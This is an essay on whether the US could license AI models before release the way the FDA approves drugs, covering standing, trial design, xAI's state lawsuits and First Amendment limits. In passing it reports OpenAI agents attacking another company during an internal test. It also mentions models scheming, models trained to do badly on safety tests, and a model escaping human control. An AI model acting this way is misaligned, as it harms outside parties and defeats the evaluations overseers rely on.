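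The associations argued that the FDA had made them spend money on their own studies, petitions and public education, at the expense of other work. They relied on *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which a housing group sued a landlord who had lied to the group's Black employees about vacant apartments. Kavanaugh replied that those lies had disrupted a counselling service the group already ran, whereas the associations were paying to oppose a policy. He said that if such spending were enough, any organisation could challenge almost any federal policy by spending a dollar against it. He also rejected the argument that somebody must be able to sue, saying that some disputes should be left to the political process. California's courts are more willing to count diverted staff time as an injury.

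If an AI agency worked like the FDA, a hospital that expected to treat the victims of an attack on somebody else would be in the same position as the doctors. The 20 hospitals with the flawed scheduling program would have a stronger case for being allowed to sue, because the attackers would damage their own systems. But the attackers would still be strangers, and Kavanaugh gave police officers objecting to a decision that might increase crime as an example of people who could not sue. Justice Thomas, in a separate opinion, questioned whether associations should be able to sue for their members at all. A developer whose model the agency refused to approve would have none of these problems.

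### Proposals for AI

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. He thought courts would struggle with complex algorithms, partly because it is hard to work out who is to blame when one goes wrong. His agency would have set standards for many algorithms and kept the most dangerous off the market until their makers had proved them safe and effective in trials.

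Interest in FDA-style approval revived with large AI models. The psychologist Gary Marcus recommended an FDA-like system to the Senate in 2023. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, said the White House was considering a process for proving models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The June executive order made the review voluntary. A month later Sriram Krishnan, the departing AI adviser, said an FDA for AI would never happen under Trump (PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026)).

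Salvador offers the most detailed design, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than some large amount of computing. To get it, the developer would describe the model, predict its abilities and show its security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements the model must meet before deployment, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" stating how the developer could use the model and what safeguards the developer must maintain.

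He chose aviation for its safety record. When he wrote, only two people had died in accidents on American commercial flights since 2010, though a collision near Washington killed 67 the following year. He acknowledges obstacles, including companies secretly using unapproved models internally and the difficulty of writing a complete list of requirements.

### How a model differs from a pill

A trial needs an endpoint, a result that researchers agree in advance to measure, such as deaths within five years. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage, among other things, because of decades of research. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk may be the greatest obstacle to copying the FDA's approach for AI. In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar complaint about the AI models the government had held back that summer,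 writing that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release".

Hacking is easier to measure. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that a model either exploits a software flaw or does not. But a model's score on a hacking test is only a stand-in for real intrusions, and a stand-in can mislead even when it is measured clearly. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives. In a trial that counted deaths, 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 given a placebo.

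AI testers can collect much larger samples than drug companies, because they can repeat a test thousands of times without endangering a patient. If a failure never occurs in *n* independent tests, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, with about 95% confidence. So 3,000 tests without a failure suggest a rate below 1 in 1,000. But if a model receives a billion requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day, and ruling out that rate with the same confidence would take three million tests without a failure. The tests must also resemble real use, and attackers look for failures the testers missed. Repeating tests does not help much in estimating the risk of a disaster caused by the release as a whole, because the release itself can't be repeated.

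Models also change after approval. Developers update them, and customers retrain them or connect them to new tools, so it can be hard to say when a model has become a new product. Aviation regulators have had the same problem. They approved Boeing's 737 MAX as a variation on a design they had first certified in 1967, and two crashes then killed 346 people. For medical devices, Congress has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes, so that the maker can carry them out without applying again. An AI agency could do the same for minor updates.

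The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions, but doctors may prescribe it for others. In one well-known study, about a fifth of American prescriptions were for unapproved uses. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of approved uses, so an agency could hardly demand proof that it was effective without specifying the tasks. The FDA has had to consider this problem for medical devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes an approach that considers how independently a device acts and how serious an incorrect output would be. That approach suits software that reads X-rays, but the hospitals fear a model that correctly does what a criminal asks.

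Finally, a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. Drug trials mostly endanger volunteers who have agreed to the risk, but OpenAI's agents attacked another company during an internal test. A failed model is also harder to contain than a failed drug, because somebody could steal the file. An AI version of the 30-day wait would therefore have to come before training or internal deployment, when the regulator would have little to judge except the developer's forecast. Enforcement would also be harder if many small companies could train dangerous models, although Carpenter and Ezell note that the largest training runs use so much computing power that data centre operators might notice them.

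### What mistakes cost

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Harm on this scale is unusual, but new drugs often turn out to have smaller safety problems. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found in 2017 that 71 of 222 new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, or 32%, later had a significant safety problem. Most of these problems led to new warnings, and only three drugs came off the market.

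Follow-up after approval is often weak as well. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised.

Delays in approving drugs also cause deaths. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. Tomas Philipson and other economists estimated in 2008 that the extra speed had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to unsafe drugs approved in the period. On those figures, the benefit of faster decisions clearly outweighed the harm. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found the same year that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their numbers.

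*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a leading model could do even more harm than delaying a medicine, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. It also says that only large companies could afford the process. Both points are reasonable, but the drug figures can't show whether approval would be worthwhile for AI. A company can stop selling a bad drug, but it may be impossible to recall a model whose weights have been published. Suppose a six-month delay costs the economy $50 billion and would prevent a possible disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The delay is worth it only if the chance of the disaster is above 5%, and nobody can estimate that chance nearly as well as the FDA can estimate a drug's risk of liver damage.

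### A trial for the hospitals' model

Suppose an AI agency required something like drug trials before a model's release. In phase 1, the developer would run the model against an isolated copy of the scheduling program. In phase 2, outside specialists would try to get past its safeguards. In phase 3, several thousand vetted customers would use it for a few months while the developer watched for misuse.

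Phase 1 would show the danger at once, since the developer's own tests have already done so. The developer would then have to add safeguards and prove that they work. If specialists made 300 attempts to break into the program and all of them failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a criminal who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting in. If 30,000 attempts failed, the upper limit would fall to 1 in 10,000, and the criminal's chance to about 1%. Automated testing could make that many attempts quickly, but the result would mean little if the criminal was more inventive than the test.

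If the whole process took six months, it would prevent about two and a half intrusions, or $25 million of damage, and give the hospitals time to replace the program. A leading developer would probably lose far more than $25 million from the delay. The agency might do better to approve the model quickly as an online service, with full access only for vetted security teams, much as the FDA limits who may prescribe certain drugs.

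The hospitals would have little say in drug-style approval. The FDA normally does not reveal that a company has applied for approval until it approves the drug, unless the company has already said so. Its approval process has no equivalent of the hearing at which neighbours can contest a reactor licence, and an answer to a petition can take 180 days, six times as long as the hospitals have. They could sue after a bad approval, but they would have to establish standing despite *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* and then persuade a judge to overrule the agency's scientists. A law that copied drug approval for AI should at least require the agency to announce each application and give anyone who runs the affected software a few weeks to submit evidence.

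## Could developers defeat a pre-release law in court?

Developers would probably challenge a law that copied drug approval in court before the new agency had approved or refused a single model. They could sue as soon as the president signed the law. The 20 hospitals with the flawed scheduling program would have to wait until a dangerous release was close, and they might still lose on standing.

The difference follows from the injury rule. A company that faces a new law must either pay to comply or risk a penalty. It can prove either injury, so it can usually sue before anyone enforces the law against it, in what lawyers call a pre-enforcement challenge. The Supreme Court allowed an early one in *Ex parte Young* (1908), after Minnesota had cut railway rates and set penalties so heavy that no railway employee would dare break the law to test it. The same reasoning helped the drug makers in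 *Abbott Laboratories*.

If a licence application costs $5 million, the developer is certain to pay that and so has standing. Each of the 20 hospitals has a 25% chance of losing $10 million, which is an expected loss of $2.5 million each, or $50 million in total. The hospitals' combined expected loss is ten times the developer's cost, but a judge might call their claim speculative.

There are decent reasons to treat the two differently. A judge can compare a law with the Constitution on the day it passes, while the hospitals' injury depends on what criminals do later. But as a result, courts hear about a safety rule's burden on a company long before they hear about the harm the rule might have prevented, if they hear about it at all.

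A developer that gets into court early can still lose. Since *Moody v. NetChoice*, a company that challenges an entire law usually needs evidence about everything the law covers.

### xAI against three states

xAI sued three states over their AI laws between December 2025 and July 2026. It began with California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from and whether any of it is copyrighted.

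According to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), xAI's two main arguments are that the state is forcing it to speak, which the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution's First Amendment restricts, and that the state is taking its trade secrets without paying for them.

Governments usually answer a forced-speech claim with *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision that applies a lenient test to laws requiring businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts. xAI wants judges to limit that test to preventing deception in advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj points out that this would endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act, and disclosure rules in finance and public health. The trade secrets claim looks weaker, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries without apparent difficulty. Its strongest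 point is that AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before the law existed, so developers could not have planned for it.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. In the meantime the law applies, and xAI has published its own summary.

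A Ninth Circuit ruling on climate reports may hint at how the court would view a pre-release law. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let California require companies to disclose greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked the requirement to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks. A list of training data sources resembles the disclosures the court allowed, while the catastrophic risk assessment that SB 53 requires of developers is closer to those it blocked.

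xAI did better in Colorado, without a judge ever deciding whether it was right. Colorado's 2024 AI Act told companies to take reasonable care that systems used for decisions about jobs, housing and loans did not discriminate. xAI sued on 9 April 2026. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that the company called developing a model an "expressive act". On 24 April the US Justice Department moved to join the suit. As Jenner & Block describes it, the department argued that the law would itself force developers to discriminate by race and sex.

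Three days later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) put the case on hold. The state's promise not to enforce the law against xAI covered anything the company did up to 14 days after a ruling on its request for an injunction. xAI did not have to make that request until 28 days after the state finished writing its rules. So the company had protection 18 days after it sued. Tamlyn Hunt waited 134 days for a dismissal. (Colorado was an unusually willing opponent, since its governor and attorney general both had doubts about the law.)

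Legislators replaced the act on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The narrower replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its rules were still an interim draft at a hearing on 26 October, so xAI's 28-day period had not yet begun.

Colorado's attorney general had said he would at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations." In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that such a statement does not bind anyone and asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules come out. The objection is fair, and a judge would probably let a company sue despite the attorney general's assurance.

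The third suit concerns Minnesota's ban on AI tools that add realistic nudity to pictures, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI sued on 27 July, almost three months after the law passed and five days before it took effect. The Justice Department took xAI's side again. The judge refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited so long, and did not discuss the merits of its free speech claim. The ruling may not be final, because xAI appealed the same day and gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026) reported in October that the company had blocked the law.

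### Is a model speech?

None of the three states requires permission to release a model. A licensing law would, and developers would argue that it restricts speech.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a carefully written licensing law would survive a court challenge. Scher has a reason to favor this conclusion, since he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI work. But he and Mark advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give AI a high level of protection.

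The First Amendment probably protects some parts of a model and not others. Engineers write, read and argue about training algorithms, so it probably covers those. Weights are trillions of numbers that nobody reads and that serve as instructions to a machine, so it probably doesn't cover them. The text a model produces is probably protected as the user's speech, much as a leaflet is the speech of whoever prints it.

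The distinction between algorithms and weights comes from a case about encryption. In the 1990s the government required Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. A Ninth Circuit panel sided with him in 1999 because programmers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision.

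Other courts have accepted that code is speech and still let governments restrict what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York upheld an order that barred a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges reasoned that the order targeted the program's ability to unlock a disc, not any idea it expressed. This is probably the best precedent for a law against publishing dangerous model weights, because the order barred publication.

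Mark and Scher's argument about weights is open to challenge. People don't read the grooves of a vinyl record any more than they read weights, but a ban on pressing records of protest songs would clearly restrict speech. A developer could argue that by publishing weights, it publishes everything the model can write. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case about a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, said she was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's words were speech.

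### Film censors and newspaper boxes

If releasing a model is speech, a licence is a prior restraint, meaning a government restriction that applies before anyone speaks. Courts are more sceptical of prior restraints than of punishment after the fact. The strongest kind is a ban on publication. In 1971 the government sought such an order to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers. The Supreme Court refused, and two justices would have required proof that publication would surely do direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

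A permit system is easier to defend if it includes certain safeguards, most of which come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that it would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because a cinema owner whose film the censors rejected had to go to court himself, could not show the film while he waited, and had no assurance of a quick ruling. In one earlier Maryland case, the first court ruling had taken four months. The Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof, that any restraint before a court ruling must be short, and that the ruling must come promptly.

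A nuclear-style licence for AI would be hard to defend under these rules. Its 137-day wait for a hearing is far too long, and the applicant has to prove that its product is safe. If release counts as speech and *Freedman* applies in full, the agency would bear the burden of proof instead, and the hospitals would no longer win when the expert evidence is evenly balanced.

Courts might not apply the *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) test in full. In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), a case about licences for sex shops and adult cinemas, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the city had to set deadlines and allow prompt court review, but did not have to go to court itself or carry the burden of proof there. She reasoned that an owner whose whole business depends on a licence has a strong incentive to challenge a refusal in court, while a cinema owner who is refused permission for one film can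 show another. A leading AI developer is more like the sex shop in this respect. But only two other justices joined that part of her opinion, and her reasoning also relied on the fact that Dallas was not judging what the shops sold.

Developers could also attack the standard for granting a licence. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), an Ohio town let its mayor decide who could put newspaper boxes on the pavement, on whatever terms he thought necessary and reasonable. The newspaper sued without applying for a permit. The Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that it could do so, because an official with unlimited discretion can favour newspapers he likes, and editors may soften their criticism to please him. A challenger in this position does not have to make the comparison that *Moody* normally requires, because the same defect affects every application.

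An AI law that let an agency refuse any model "in the public interest" would invite this kind of suit, and the developer could bring it before training the model. The government would reply that the Court limited its ruling to permits closely connected with expression, and gave building permits as an example of a requirement that rarely works as censorship. The building permit comparison fits better if the agency tests whether a model can break into hospital software, but an agency that reads the model's answers about politics is closer to the mayor.

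### Hacking, weapons and foreign governments

That difference also affects how strictly a judge would examine the law. A rule that targets speech because of its subject or message must pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a rule that fits it closely. A rule that restricts speech only as a side effect faces intermediate scrutiny. Courts have sometimes let governments skip most of the *Freedman* safeguards for such rules, as the Supreme Court did in 2002 for permits to hold large events in Chicago's parks.

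Mark and Scher argue that safety tests look for dangerous conduct, such as scheming or seeking power, and so do not censor anything. This argument works well for hacking but less well for biological weapons, where the danger lies in written instructions and a test has to examine what the text says. They accept that a court could well apply strict scrutiny to a rule requiring such a test, but think the rule could still survive.

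Mark and Scher's main authority is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach peaceful dispute resolution to two foreign groups on its terrorist list, without proof that either planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher conclude that a future harm can justify restricting speech. But the Court stressed that the law covered only help given in coordination with those groups and left people free to speak independently, and a company that posts model weights publicly is not coordinating with any terrorist.

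*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) helps the government more. Congress had ordered the app's Chinese owner to sell its American business or lose access to the US market, because China might use the data of some 170 million American users for spying. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law without dissent. It did not require proof that China had already taken the data, and gave substantial weight to the government's judgement about what China might do.

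An AI licensing law would also rest on a forecast. But the TikTok law concerned a foreign adversary and was about data more than content, Congress had spent years gathering evidence, and the Court emphasised that its ruling was narrow. Courts would more readily defer to Congress about a model that testers had watched break into a power company's network than about one that might someday escape human control.

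### Taking a licence away

Due process, the right that Houston's teachers relied on, also limits how an agency can withdraw a licence. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), a Georgia clergyman who drove between three rural congregations lost his driving licence after a five-year-old rode her bicycle into his car. He was uninsured and could not post security for the $5,000 her parents claimed, and Georgia refused to consider whether he was at fault. The Supreme Court held that a licence can be essential to earning a living, and that the state must hold a hearing on whether he was likely to be liable before withdrawing his licence.

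A developer that has built its business on an approved model could make the same argument. A developer that has only applied has a weaker case, because hoping for a licence does not create a property right. Mark and Scher consider the due process risk small, but recommend that the law specify what a developer is entitled to and from when. Otherwise, a company that has spent $1 billion on training with the agency's knowledge may claim it had a right to release the model.

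An agency can still act quickly in an emergency. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Court let New York suspend a racehorse trainer without a full hearing after a drug test on his horse, as long as he got one promptly afterwards. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to warn a licence holder and give it a chance to comply before withdrawing its licence, unless the holder broke the rules wilfully or public health or safety requires otherwise. An agency could therefore switch off a licensed model that was attacking hospitals and hold the hearing the following week.

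### Writing a law that survives

Congress would have to pass the law itself. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher doubt that any existing statute gives an agency that power over AI models in general. They also warn that agencies write rules slowly. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment 60, and review of the final rule another 90, for a total of 240 days, not counting drafting. Developers might release two or three new models in that time. Congress can shorten or waive most of these steps, but then the agency would have a thinner record to support its rules in court.

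A fixed deadline for each decision would address the delay problem in *Freedman*, but Congress also has to decide what happens when the agency misses it. Automatic approval would allow the release of untested models, as the Institute for Security and Technology warned, and automatic refusal would resemble the Maryland film board's system. A compromise would hold the model back for, say, 45 days, after which the agency would have to persuade a judge to extend the delay. In the hospitals' case, 45 days would prevent about 0.6 intrusions, or $6 million of damage.

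Clear criteria help a pre-release law survive a challenge under *Lakewood*. An agency that may refuse a model that breaks into more than a stated share of a set of test systems has much less room for favouritism than one that looks for "unreasonable risk". Mark and Scher suggest borrowing from safety policies that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published, and a company would struggle to call its own thresholds arbitrary. However, a precise test goes out of date, and a developer can train a model to do badly on it. The agency could keep the test systems secret and publish only the method and the pass mark.

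Lawmakers can reduce the other risks more easily. They can leave political opinions out of the tests, let developers black out trade secrets in public reports, as SB 53 does, and apply the law only to models released after it passes. They can also let the agency attach conditions, so that a model whose weights are too dangerous to publish might still be available as an online service. That would make it easier to show that the law restricts no more speech than it needs to.

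Prompt court review would help both sides. The TikTok law sent every challenge straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, and the Supreme Court upheld the law 268 days after the president signed it. An AI law would need a much faster track for individual models, with a first ruling in perhaps two weeks. Congress could open that track to people who run affected software, so that a hospital could contest an approval as quickly as a developer could contest a refusal. The hospital would still have to prove an injury, which would be nearly self-evident for a developer refused approval.
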